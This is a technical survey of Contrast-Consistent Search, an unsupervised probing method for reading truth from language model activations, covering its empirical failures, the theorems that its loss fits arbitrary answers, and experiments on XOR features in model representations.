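Roger found that CCS probes often do not give confident and opposite probabilities on new questions, as they should if CCS worked by finding a feature that behaves like truth. The loss on held-out questions was sometimes above 0.2, which a probe would get by ignoring the text and always answering 0.4. The well-separated probabilities in the 2022 paper's first figure came from the training set, and Burns acknowledged that the paper had mistakenly left this out.

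The probes had overfitted. They often gave both texts of a pair a high probability, or both a low one, but still ranked the right text above the wrong one. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" text 0.99 and the "No" text 0.90. The consistency loss is 0.79 and the confidence loss is 0.81, for a total of 1.60, eight times the loss of the constant answer. The averaged prediction is (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545, so the probe still answers "Yes", and the pair counts as a success if that is correct.

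Burns replied that held-out loss matters less for a method without labels, since a researcher can always add the new questions to the training data. He cared mainly about whether CCS separated the answers into two groups accurately. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way to sort answers, but it does not support the argument that CCS finds truth because truth is one of the few features with a low loss. The probes often did not have a low loss on new questions.

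Fry and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. They trained CCS on UnifiedQA with BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about short passages. The probe's outputs looked confident when it used activations from the encoder, but its accuracy was 52 per cent. With decoder activations, the outputs clustered strongly around 0.5, and accuracy was 98 per cent. If those outputs were ordinary probabilities, answers scored close to 0.5 should be right about half the time.

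This can happen because the probe's answer is "Yes" whenever θ·(φ⁺ − φ⁻) is above zero, where φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the two normalised activations. The constant b cancels, and the size of the difference does not matter, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same answer as 0.99 and 0.01. Fry and colleagues suggest no longer reading CCS outputs as probabilities.

The outputs can still be useful for ranking answers. *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*, a student project by Byun and Baker, used the gap between a pair's two outputs to decide which answers to keep. On film reviews, this filter kept 29 per cent of the answers at 99 per cent accuracy, while the best filter based on the model's own outputs kept 8 per cent. It did not notably improve calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual success rates.

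On BoolQ, the probe that was almost always right gave outputs near one half. This weakens Burns's plan to distinguish the model's beliefs from human opinion by how confident each probe's outputs were.

### Are the contrast pairs doing the work?

In May 2023, Scott Emmons argued that the contrast pairs, rather than the consistency loss, account for almost all of CCS's accuracy. As Farquhar and colleagues summarise his evidence, the 2022 paper's results show that the PCA probe, which has no consistency loss, is roughly 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS.

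That ratio slightly overstates how close PCA comes to CCS, because guessing would already achieve 70 per cent of CCS's 71.2 per cent accuracy. Emmons used an average of 69.2 per cent for PCA, slightly lower than the 70.1 given earlier. Counting only the accuracy above 50 per cent, PCA then achieves about 91 per cent of what CCS does. The gap is still small, and Emmons pointed out that it might have nothing to do with consistency, because CCS can adjust its threshold while the PCA probe's is fixed at zero.

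Similar accuracy does not imply similar answers, so Farquhar and colleagues counted how often CCS and PCA agree. They compared the result with what two independent methods would achieve. On a yes-no question, two methods agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, this gives 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. CCS and PCA agreed more often than the formula predicts in every combination of model and dataset that Farquhar and colleagues tried. They take this as support for Emmons, and as a hint that results about today's methods may carry over to future ones built on other principles.

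Agreeing more often than independence predicts shows little, though, because any two methods that track the right answer at all should do so to some extent. Suppose half the questions are so easy that both methods always get them right, and on the other half each is right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Both have an accuracy of 80 per cent, so the formula predicts agreement of 68 per cent. They would actually agree on 76 per cent, because they find the same questions easy.

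Nor is PCA as free of consistency as the comparison assumes. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, repeat a piece of algebra that they credit to Belrose and colleagues. If A and B are the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

PCA finds the direction that maximizes the left side. The first two terms on the right grow when scores lie far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term grows when the two texts of a pair get opposite scores, which is consistency. CCS and PCA may agree partly because both favor directions with these two properties.

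In a more direct test, Schouten and Bloem removed one part of the CCS loss at a time, using Llama-2-7b on five datasets where CCS works well. Average accuracy stayed between 81 and 100 per cent with only the confidence loss, but fell to between 60 and 70 per cent with only the consistency loss. A direction along which the activations hardly vary gives every text a probability near 0.5, so its answers are consistent but uninformative. The confidence loss steers the search towards directions with high variance instead, much as PCA does.

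Fry and colleagues reached a similar view after writing several new losses and finding that more than one gave high accuracy. They concluded that the data needs to reveal the displacement between the two texts of a pair, and that the particular formula for the loss is not essential.

### Where the searches pick different features

Emmons's argument concerns averages over the 2022 experiments, and on particular datasets the choice of search can matter a great deal. Schouten and Bloem usually read the activation at the answer word, where PCA and CCS did about equally well. When they read it at the full stop that follows, PCA failed on three datasets:

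| Dataset | CCS, median accuracy | PCA, first component | Best later component |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 94 (fourth) |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 97 (second) |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 92 (second) |

The contrast pairs did yield an accurate direction among the first four principal components, but it was not the one with the most variance. CCS found it and PCA did not. PCA did better on BoolQ with UnifiedQA's encoder, where Fry and colleagues got 78 per cent from it, compared with 52 per cent for CCS. Two probes that far apart in accuracy must disagree on at least a quarter of the questions, so here the two methods had found different directions.

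The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect, as Roger found with GPT-J. In the 2022 experiments the answer was always the last token, and Roger added text after it. Adding a full stop changed nothing, but adding a confirmation such as "That's right!" or a request for a judgement made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J's last layer. A probe trained with labels on the same activations did as well as before, so the information was still there and CCS had failed to find it. CCS did better on activations from eight layers earlier, and none of the added text affected the results for UnifiedQA.

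Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract information in its middle layers, then discards what isn't needed to predict the next token. He could not explain why the labelled probe still worked at the end of the network. Bashkansky and colleagues later reported improving the weak results on models of this kind.

The clearest case of two candidate directions in ordinary data comes from COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. Schouten and Bloem ranked orthogonal directions by how strongly the two texts of a pair move in opposite ways along them. On COPA, two directions stood out. The first predicted the right answer only 53 per cent of the time, and the second 70 per cent. Schouten and Bloem read the examples with the most extreme scores on the first direction and found that it seemed to track whether the chosen event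 was pleasant or unpleasant. For example, choosing "I smiled at him" over "I confronted him" changes the mood of the text as well as its truth.

The mood of the answers in these prompts came with the questions; nobody had added it deliberately. It flipped between the two texts often enough to rank above truth. Over 30 random starts, CCS's accuracy on the same activations ranged from 51 to 68 per cent, with a median of 55.

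## The proof that the loss fits any set of answers

The mood of the answers in COPA was a rival feature that happened to be in the data. In December 2023, Farquhar and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proved a more general result. For any way of answering a list of yes-no questions, however silly, some probe gives exactly those answers and has the lowest possible CCS loss. They also proved a version for probes with higher losses, which are closer to what training produces.

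The proofs use only school algebra. Their implications for CCS are harder to determine, because CCS applies the loss to a linear probe on a trained model's activations, and the proofs involve neither the probe nor the activations.

### Theorem 1: any answers at zero loss

Let h be a rule that assigns 1 ("Yes") or 0 ("No") to every question q. It could give the correct answers, the answers most people would give, or the results of coin tosses. Theorem 1 concerns the probe that copies the rule on the "Yes" text and reverses it on the "No" text:

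p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

According to the theorem, this probe has a loss of zero and its averaged prediction is h(q). The proof puts the two values into the formulas for CCS:

- Consistency loss: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0.
- Confidence loss: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}² = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because h is either 0 or 1, so one of the two values is 0.
- Prediction: ½[p(x⁺) + (1 − p(x⁻))] = ½[h + h] = h.

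Both losses are squares and can't be negative, so no probe can do better.

For an absurd example, let the rule answer "Yes" whenever the question contains the letter "o":

| Question | Correct answer | Rule's answer | p("Yes" text) | p("No" text) | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the moon made of cheese? | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is gold a metal? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
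| Is Paris in Spain? | No | No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is right about gold and Paris and wrong about cats and the moon. Reversing all four answers would still leave two right and two wrong, so the rule is not truth with its sign reversed. All 16 possible sets of answers to the four questions have zero loss, including the correct one. For 600 questions, the usual size of a training set in the 2022 experiments, there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers.

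The loss allows so many sets of answers because it is an average over pairs, and each term involves only one pair. For a pair to have zero loss, its two probabilities must add up to 1 and one of them must be 0. That leaves two options, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the choice for one pair doesn't affect the loss for any other. The sign ambiguity is the special case in which every pair switches at once. Labels for 25 of the 600 questions would settle those 25 pairs, but the formula would still allow either option for each of the other 575.

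A probe that detected only the letter "o" would have a loss above zero, because it would give both texts about the moon a probability of 1 even though they contradict each other. The probe in the theorem has to detect whether the final word matches the rule's answer. Truth has the same form, since a text in a contrast pair is true when its final word matches the correct answer. Schouten and Bloem therefore expect any binary variable, not just truth, to be consistent in this way. They see this as an advantage, because researchers can then use CCS to look for other features.

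The proof works equally well if h(q) is what a typical person believes, which is a more realistic concern than a language model answering questions by their spelling. The probe is then the human simulator from the SmartVault example, and it also has zero loss.

### Making the confidence loss symmetric

The probe in Theorem 1 gives probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which a sigmoid can approach but never reach. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the loss is 0.0001, so an actual probe's loss could be very close to zero. But trained probes often have much higher losses, and the second theorem covers those.

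Its proof reverses a probe's answer to a question by flipping both probabilities, which means replacing each p with 1 − p. The original confidence loss gets in the way, because it rewards a probability near 0 but not one near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore replace it with

min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}²

This is zero whenever at least one of the two probabilities is 0 or 1. It also removes the bias towards low probabilities. For a probe that gives every text the same probability, 0.4 and 0.6 now tie for the lowest loss.

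Suppose a probe gives a "Yes" text a probability of 0.8 and the matching "No" text 0.3. Flipping the two values changes the probe's answer, but its effect on the loss depends on which version is in use:

| | Before the flip | After the flip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p("Yes" text), p("No" text) | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.7 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.75 ("Yes") | 0.25 ("No") |
| Consistency loss | 0.01 | 0.01 |
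| Original confidence loss | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Symmetric confidence loss | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Total with original confidence loss | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Total with symmetric confidence loss | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Under the original loss, the flip cuts the total in half, so a theorem that the losses are equal would be false. In general, flipping lowers the original loss when the two probabilities add up to more than 1, raises it when they add up to less, and leaves it unchanged when they add up to exactly 1.

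Exchanging the two probabilities instead of flipping them would have avoided the correction. The "Yes" text then gets 0.3 and the "No" text 0.8, and the prediction again changes from 0.75 to 0.25. The original loss stays at 0.10 because the exchange changes neither the sum of the two values nor the smaller one. Exchanging the values on the right pairs can produce any set of answers. The published proof needs the symmetric loss, but the original loss is no better at singling out truth.

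### Theorem 2: any answers at the same loss

For any probe p, let f(q) be its answer to question q, which is 1 if the averaged prediction is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Let g be any other rule for answering the questions. A new probe p′ keeps both of p's probabilities wherever f and g agree, and flips both wherever they disagree. Theorem 2 states that p′ has the same symmetric loss as p and gives g's answers.

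Farquhar and colleagues define the new probe using a continuous form of "exclusive or", a ⊕ b = (1 − a)b + (1 − b)a. If b is 0, the result is a, and if b is 1, it is 1 − a. The new probe is p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g). Because f ⊕ g equals 1 exactly where the two sets of answers differ, p′ changes p to 1 − p only there.

Nothing changes on the pairs where f and g agree. For a flipped pair, writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the two probabilities, the proof has three steps:

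- The new consistency loss is [(1 − p⁺) − (1 − (1 − p⁻))]² = [1 − p⁺ − p⁻]². The old one was [p⁺ + p⁻ − 1]². The expressions in brackets differ only in sign, so their squares are equal.
- The symmetric confidence loss depends on the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Flipping exchanges p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The same four numbers remain, with the same minimum.
- The new prediction is ½[(1 − p⁺) + p⁻], which is 1 minus the old prediction. A "Yes" becomes a "No" and the reverse.

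The last step has a small gap when the old prediction is exactly 0.5. The new prediction is then also 0.5, and the classifier answers "No" both times. This happens only when a probe gives both texts of a pair exactly the same probability, and it makes no practical difference.

To see the theorem at work, take a probe that answers all four of the earlier questions correctly and convert it to the rule about the letter "o":

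| Question | Probabilities before | Prediction | Probabilities after | Prediction | Symmetric loss before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Are cats mammals? | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Is the moon made of cheese? | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Is gold a metal? | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.10 |

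The average loss is 0.045 for both probes, while accuracy falls from four out of four to two out of four.

Theorem 1 covers only probes with zero loss, which real probes may never reach. Theorem 2 shows that even among probes with nonzero loss, the formula gives no reason to expect those with lower loss to detect truth better. Whatever loss a truth-detecting probe has, every other set of answers has a probe with the same loss. Keeping the training run with the lowest loss therefore needs some other justification.

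### From rules on paper to features in a model

The theorems prove that consistency and confidence on contrast pairs do not define truth. It follows, as Farquhar and colleagues conclude, that nobody can defend CCS by pointing to the reasoning behind its loss.

They also present their work as a refutation of the 2022 paper's claim that few other features in a language model satisfy the consistency structure. The theorems alone can't refute this claim, because it is about features that models actually have. A list of coin tosses made after a model's training satisfies Theorem 1, but no model contains it as a feature. Refuting the claim requires finding other features that satisfy the structure inside actual models, and they look for some in their experiments with planted words and opinions.

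Farquhar and colleagues state that the theorems show only that such probes exist. The theorems do not show that training finds these probes, or that the kind of probe used in CCS can match them. In the theorems, the probe's answer to each question can be set separately. CCS uses a linear probe, which applies the same weights to every question, so its answers to different questions constrain each other.

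Farquhar and colleagues cite a similar result on disentangled representations, in which separate numbers stand for separate properties of the data, such as an object's size and colour. Locatello and colleagues (2019) found that such representations seemingly cannot be identified without supervision. These results show that a method needs some further assumption, but a reasonable assumption might still be enough.

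### Can the probe and the model make up for the loss?

Burns and colleagues combined the loss with a small linear probe and assumed that the activations contain a direction that separates true from false texts. On this view, the loss only has to distinguish among the features that a trained model makes easy to read. The rule about the letter "o" would not be a serious competitor, because computing whether a text's final word fits that rule is of little use to a model. Burns made a broader version of this argument in a companion essay, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, where he wrote that deep learning has special structure that researchers can exploit.

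This reply is strong because ordinary supervised learning relies on the same kind of help. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on 600 questions with correct labels. The loss doesn't depend on the classifier's answer to question 601, so a sufficiently flexible classifier could fit all the labels and still give either answer to it. Researchers trust a linear classifier on new questions because it is simple and the activations are informative. If fitting arbitrary answers were enough to discredit a method, it would discredit supervised probes too.

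But the problem is worse for CCS than for a classifier trained on labels. Labels determine the answers to the 600 training questions, and the researcher can hold back other labelled questions to check whether the classifier generalises. The CCS loss doesn't determine the answer to any training question, so everything that points towards truth has to come from the activations, the form of the probe and the training procedure.

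A model's activations do sometimes seem to lead CCS to accurate answers. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs, drawing 32 random samples of each size. The probes often did well with very little data, and sometimes with a single pair, although the results for one pair varied widely between datasets. The loss on a single pair contains no information about any other question, so this accuracy must come from how the model arranges its activations. The experiment somewhat favored the method, because it used the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy for each model and dataset, and finding that prompt requires labels.

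Farquhar and colleagues answer that the case for CCS then rests on inductive bias, which *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) defines as the structural assumptions that limit which solutions a learning algorithm considers. In CCS, the bias could depend on the prompt, the optimiser and the choice of model, and Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these leads to truth. The feature that the bias favours might be knowledge, the difference between the "Yes" and "No" endings (which normalisation only partly removes), or something else.

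*The Loss Is Not Enough* suggests what the missing argument might look like. It studies contrastive representation learning, a separate technique that trains a network, called an encoder, by comparing examples. There too, the objective does not determine a unique solution if the examples are not diverse enough. But the paper specifies that a helpful bias must favour encoders that approximately undo the process that generated the data, so that they recover the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection. With such a target, one can ask whether a particular architecture helps to reach it.

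*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) comes closest to such a statement for CCS. According to that paper, CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most salient feature left after normalisation removes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" endings.

Salience matters because the confidence loss steers the search towards high-variance directions. When Schouten and Bloem trained probes on film reviews with that loss alone, the probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the direction of greatest variance. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone almost entirely avoided high-variance directions.

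They also expect the intended feature to be salient in many cases because of how researchers write contrast pairs. This is the beginning of an argument for the bias that CCS needs. But the argument depends on how well the researcher has isolated truth, because any other property that changes along with the answer gets the same advantage. Careful wording can remove some of these properties, such as the mood of the answers in COPA, but not agreement with human opinion, which flips with the answer however the researcher words the question.

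How much the missing argument matters depends on the use. On questions with known answers, a researcher can measure whether the bias works, and the accuracies from 2022 count in favour of CCS. Researchers are still making such measurements, and Anthropic, an AI company, has tested unsupervised methods on Llama 3.1 in the presence of salient features other than truth. But accuracy can't be measured on questions that nobody can answer, so a user would need some other reason to believe that the bias still favours truth.

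Vikrant Varma, who presented the work of Farquhar and colleagues in a July 2024 talk, suggested looking for such a reason in the inner workings of models, by studying whether they represent truth in a structurally different way from other features. The theorems do not rule out such a difference, because they cover only the two probabilities that a probe gives to each pair, which are all the loss can measure.

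## Which rival answers a linear probe can reach

Farquhar and colleagues leave open how many of the rival answers in their theorems a linear probe can reach. It can reach nearly all of them on the training questions if the model is wide enough, but far fewer on new questions, because there the model's activations have to encode the rival answer.

### Answers to the training questions

The following derivation does not come from any of the papers, and it needs only linear algebra. Take n contrast pairs, which give 2n normalised activations with d entries each. Subtracting the means makes the "Yes" activations add up to zero, and the "No" activations too. Whatever direction a probe uses, its scores must therefore also add up to zero within each group. Suppose the activations have no other linear dependence, which requires d to be at least 2n − 2. Then for any list of scores that meets those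 two conditions, some direction produces it. A probe can fit a chosen set of answers as follows:

- Pick a number m for each question, positive for "Yes" and negative for "No", so that the numbers add up to zero.
- Find the direction that gives each "Yes" text the score m and each "No" text the score −m. It exists because both groups of scores add up to zero.
- Set the constant b to zero. The two probabilities are then σ(m) and σ(−m), which add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero.
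- Multiply all the weights by a large number c. The confidence loss for each pair is σ(−c|m|)², which approaches zero as c grows.

For the four questions about cats, the moon, gold and Paris, the rule about the letter "o" gives the answers No, Yes, Yes and No. The scores −1, 1, 1 and −1 add up to zero, so six dimensions are enough. Multiplying the weights by five gives probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007 and a loss of about 0.00004.

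If the answers are not evenly split, the rarer answer gets scores further from zero. With 599 "Yes" answers and one "No", each "Yes" question can have a score of 1 and the "No" question a score of −599. Normalisation excludes only two of the 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of answers to 600 questions, all "Yes" and all "No", because scores with the same sign can't add up to zero.

Those 600 pairs come from a single prompt and require 1,198 dimensions. Pooling nine prompts gives 5,400 pairs, which require 10,798 dimensions. The widths below come from the models' published specifications. Chinchilla is a 70-billion-parameter model that Farquhar and colleagues studied.

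| Model | Width | Most pairs the derivation covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa, T5, UnifiedQA | 1,024 | 513 |
| DeBERTa | 1,536 | 769 |
| GPT-J, T0 | 4,096 | 2,049 |
| Chinchilla | 8,192 | 4,097 |

With one prompt, DeBERTa, GPT-J and T0 are wide enough for a linear probe to give almost any set of answers at almost no loss, provided their activations have no further dependence. The three narrowest models are not quite wide enough, and no model is wide enough when nine prompts are pooled.

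Truth may not be the only solution even when a model has too few dimensions for the probe to fit every set of scores exactly. A low loss only requires scores that are large and have the right sign, so the probe may still be able to fit many arbitrary sets of answers. The nine versions of a question may also have similar activations, which would make it easier for the probe to give all nine the same arbitrary answer. Pooling prompts restricts the probe, but we can't tell by how much from the number of dimensions alone.

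### Answers that carry over to new questions

A probe that fits 600 coin tosses will give some answer to a new question, but that answer will be unrelated to the 601st toss. Such a probe should also tend to have a high loss on new pairs, so a researcher can detect it without labels. Burns's advice to add new questions to the training data removes this check, because the probe can then fit arbitrary answers to those questions too.

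A rival answer remains possible only if the activations encode it in a form that a linear probe can read, and if it flips when the final word changes. Agreement with Alice's opinion meets the second condition.

Farquhar and colleagues ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, and some of their probes sorted the questions by that word. Both texts of a pair end in the same word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would have a high loss. A probe can sort the questions by that word at a low loss only if it detects the exclusive-or (XOR) of the word and the label. The XOR of two properties is 1 when exactly one of them holds and 0 otherwise.

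| End of the text | Label is "positive" | Word is "Banana" | XOR | XOR after normalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| negative. Shed | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last column flips within each pair, in opposite directions for "Banana" and "Shed". A probe that reads it will classify every "Shed" review as positive and every "Banana" review as negative, or the reverse. Normalisation subtracts the average of the "positive" group and of the "negative" group, which removes the label's own effect. It doesn't remove the XOR of label and word, because the XOR averages 0.5 in both groups.

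Truth is also a combination with the label, so a step that removed every such combination would remove truth too.

A linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or from separate signals for the two properties. Let F(a, b) be the probe's score when the label is a and the other property is b. Because F is a weighted sum plus a constant, F(0,0) + F(1,1) equals F(0,1) + F(1,0). An exclusive-or would need both scores in the first sum to be below the threshold and both in the second to be above it, which would make the first sum smaller. The probe can therefore get at most three of the four combinations right, for example by computing "or". If a probe is more than 75 per cent accurate on data balanced across the four combinations, the activations must contain something beyond the two separate signals.

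### Do models encode exclusive-ors?

Sam Marks, who had studied how language models represent true and false statements, doubted that a model would encode anything as useless as the exclusive-or of a label and "banana". Rohin Shah, a co-author of the paper by Farquhar and colleagues, replied that the model did so in their setting. He guessed that models often compute such combinations, though not for every pair of features. Marks ran experiments to prove him wrong and concluded that Shah was right. He reported the experiments on the Alignment Forum in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (Marks, 2024).

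He paired 1,500 statements, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", with their negations. He put "Alice:" in front of both texts in half the pairs and "Bob:" in front of both texts in the rest. For each text he took the activation at the final full stop from layer 14 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. He then trained probes with labels for three features (whether the text begins with "Alice", whether it contains "not" and whether it is true) and for their exclusive-ors.

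Each probe had 5,120 dimensions and only 2,400 training texts, so it could probably have fitted any labels. The informative figure is its accuracy on the 600 texts that Marks held back. On those texts, the probes for exclusive-ors were perfect or nearly perfect in every case he checked, including "Alice" with "not", a combination he couldn't think of a use for.

Another of Marks's tests is closer to CCS. He grouped the statements by whether they were negated, then subtracted each group's average activation from the activations in that group. A linear probe could then no longer detect "not", but it could still detect the exclusive-or of "not" with "Alice", and of "not" with truth. He also found accurate probes for the exclusive-or in texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

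As a control, Marks shuffled the model's weights. Probes could still detect "Alice" and "not", but on their exclusive-or they did no better than the 75 per cent a probe can get by computing "or" instead. The model's training therefore seems to matter. Some other probes on the shuffled model scored below 50 per cent, which made readers suspicious. Marks traced this to the way he had split a small balanced dataset. If most statements about India in the training set were true, most of those in the test set had to be false, so a probe that had learned "India means true" would do worse than chance. He reran the experiment with 10,000 texts to check that larger samples avoid the problem.

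One reader tried to reproduce the main result on product reviews, using a different model and 100,000 training examples. Probes for the separate features reached more than 90 per cent accuracy, but probes for the exclusive-or of "Alice" and the review's tone never exceeded 75 per cent. The reader had low confidence in this result, but a probe that had learned only "or" would be expected to perform this way. Exclusive-ors may therefore be easy to read in some models and datasets and absent in others.

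### Where exclusive-ors might come from

Marks put most weight on the idea that the exclusive-or is a by-product of other computations. A model might have a use for detecting when two properties hold together. The first name "Michael" and the last name "Jordan", for instance, jointly identify a famous person. Once the activations contain "and" as a separate signal, a probe can calculate

a XOR b = a + b − 2(a AND b).

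This gives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both names are present and 1 when only one is. No single useful feature corresponds to "Alice" and "not" appearing together, but a probe might combine many features that are each weakly related to that combination. Marks was somewhat surprised that such noisy signals could add up to near-perfect accuracy.

Another reader suggested interference. If the same parts of the network help to compute two features, the presence of one may slightly but systematically change how the activations encode the other, and a probe can exploit that change. Shah expected some exclusive-ors to arise by accident in this way and others to be useful. For example, to process "not", a model must reverse the truth of what follows, and reversing one property depending on another is an exclusive-or.

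*Compressed Computation* (2025) supports the by-product account with a toy network for computing "and". The circuits that compute "and" also let a linear probe read the exclusive-or, at the price of larger weights. The network has four groups of outputs, and the paper gives the weights that a probe needs on each group:

| Feature | Weights on the four groups | Length of the weight vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
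| First input | 4, −4, 8/3, −8/3 | 6.8 |
| XOR of both inputs | 0, 20/3, 20/3, −40/3 | 16.3 |

A probe needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall to read the exclusive-or as to read the simple feature. Training methods that penalise large weights will therefore tend to produce probes that use the simple feature. This may explain why probes often work on new kinds of text even if exclusive-ors are common.

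The puzzle arises because a feature a and "a XOR b" are identical on texts without property b, so a probe trained only on those texts can't separate them. If both were equally strong, the probe would give them equal weight, and their contributions would cancel on texts with b. If a is twice as strong and the probe weights each signal by its strength, the score's size is 4 + 1 = 5 on the training texts and 4 − 1 = 3 on texts with b, so the probe still answers correctly. In Marks's data, "not" and "Alice" appeared along the first and third principal components, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. His truth probe also transferred well from "Alice" statements to "Bob" statements, but less well from plain statements to negated ones.

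This difference in strength protects CCS less. Normalisation removes one of the simple features a probe would normally find, "the label is positive", and the other, "the word is Banana", does not flip within a contrast pair. That leaves combinations with the label, and truth is one of them. Farquhar and colleagues also trained their CCS probes with no penalty on large weights.

If a model combined each of a question's N features with the label in this way, there would be N rivals, or about 2ᴺ if it also combined features with each other. A reader of Marks's post used a theorem by Forster to prove that a model of limited width can't make all these combinations readable. It would need at least 2^(N/2) dimensions, so the model that Marks studied, which has 5,120, could make them all readable for at most 24 features. Shah considered large combinations unlikely anyway, since they are less useful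 than pairs and less likely to arise by accident.

Marks thought researchers might be able to deal with rivals such as "true according to Alice", but not with arbitrary combinations of features. If those combinations turned out not to affect probes in practice, he would have a higher opinion of CCS. Shah worried more about Alice's opinion, which is useful for a language model to represent, than about the odd combinations, which he expected to be weak. He liked both linear probes and contrast pairs but would nearly always use them with labels.

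Exclusive-ors may also help explain the accuracies from 2022. Marks had wondered how the small models in those experiments could understand such awkward prompts. He suggests that the exclusive-or of "the review contains 'great'" and "the label is 'positive'" would predict the right answer well. A probe could then score well on reviews by combining such word-level clues, without using any general representation of truth.

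### When the rival is stronger than truth

Suppose truth and one rival both meet the two conditions, so a linear probe can read either. Truth contributes 1 or −1 to the normalised activations along one axis, and the rival contributes 3 or −3 along a perpendicular axis. The rival matches the right answer on half the questions. A probe along either axis gives the two texts in a pair opposite scores, so the consistency loss is zero and only the confidence loss matters.

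With a weight vector of length 2, the truth probe's scores are 2 and −2. Its loss is σ(−2)² = 0.119², or about 0.014. The rival's scores are 6 and −6, and its loss is σ(−6)², or about 0.000006. Longer weight vectors reduce both losses:

| Length of the weight vector | Loss of the truth probe | Loss of the rival probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.072 | 0.0022 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.000006 |
| 6 | 0.000006 | less than 10⁻¹⁵ |

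If the weights can grow without limit, both probes' losses approach zero, so the loss doesn't distinguish between them. For weight vectors of any fixed length, the rival probe has the lower loss. PCA also ranks the rival above truth, because the rival's variance is nine times as large.

In practice, training runs for a limited number of steps, so the length of the weight vector matters even without a penalty. For Chinchilla, Farquhar and colleagues started from random weights with a total length of about 1 and made 1,000 updates with a learning rate of 0.001. Their optimiser usually changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update, so each weight could move by about 1 in total, and the vector of 8,192 weights could reach a length of about 90. In this example, that is more than enough to make both losses negligible, but a feature a hundred times weaker would still have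 a substantial loss.

Runs that differ only in their starting weights can also settle on different features. With b fixed at zero, ordinary gradient descent increases the weight on whichever feature the probe's initial answers follow, truth or the rival, and shrinks the weight on the other. The initial answers follow truth only when its weight is more than three times the rival's, which is the case for about 20 per cent of random starting directions. Keeping the best of ten runs would almost always select the rival.

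The example assumes that truth is weaker. If the strengths were reversed, the same calculation would favour truth by the same margin.

### What a unique solution would require

Statisticians have long studied when data determine their hidden causes. This work includes the 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues on disentangled representations, as well as positive results under stronger assumptions. In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) unify several of these positive results in one theorem.

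In their framework, the distribution of the hidden concepts is unknown, and so is the process that turns concepts into activations, which they call mixing. A researcher observes only the activations. The concepts are not uniquely determined if one can transform them and adjust the mixing so that the activations keep the same distribution. For instance, the activations stay the same if one doubles a concept's values and halves its effect per unit.

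The theorem compares two sets of transformations: those that turn one permitted distribution of concepts into another, and those that a permitted mixing can compensate for. If every transformation that belongs to both sets is harmless, such as a reordering of the concepts, the solution is unique apart from such changes. The theorem also assumes that the permitted distributions cover the same range of concept values and that different values have distinguishable effects on the activations.

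Squires and Ravikumar apply this to independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals. Assuming that the concepts are independent is not enough to identify them, because many non-linear transformations preserve independence. Assuming linear mixing rules out most of these transformations, but still allows rotations when the concepts are normally distributed, since rotating a round cloud of points leaves it unchanged. They state that if at most one concept is normally distributed and all have a variance of 1, only the order of the concepts remains undetermined. Reversing a concept's sign also preserves these assumptions, so the sign is undetermined too.

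Their other main example is sparse dictionary learning, which assumes that only a few of many concepts are active at once. If at most s are active, uniqueness requires that the concepts mix linearly and that every set of 2s concepts has linearly independent directions. The solution is then unique up to the order and scale of the concepts. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features in language models, usually don't meet the independence condition. They can return quite different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes.

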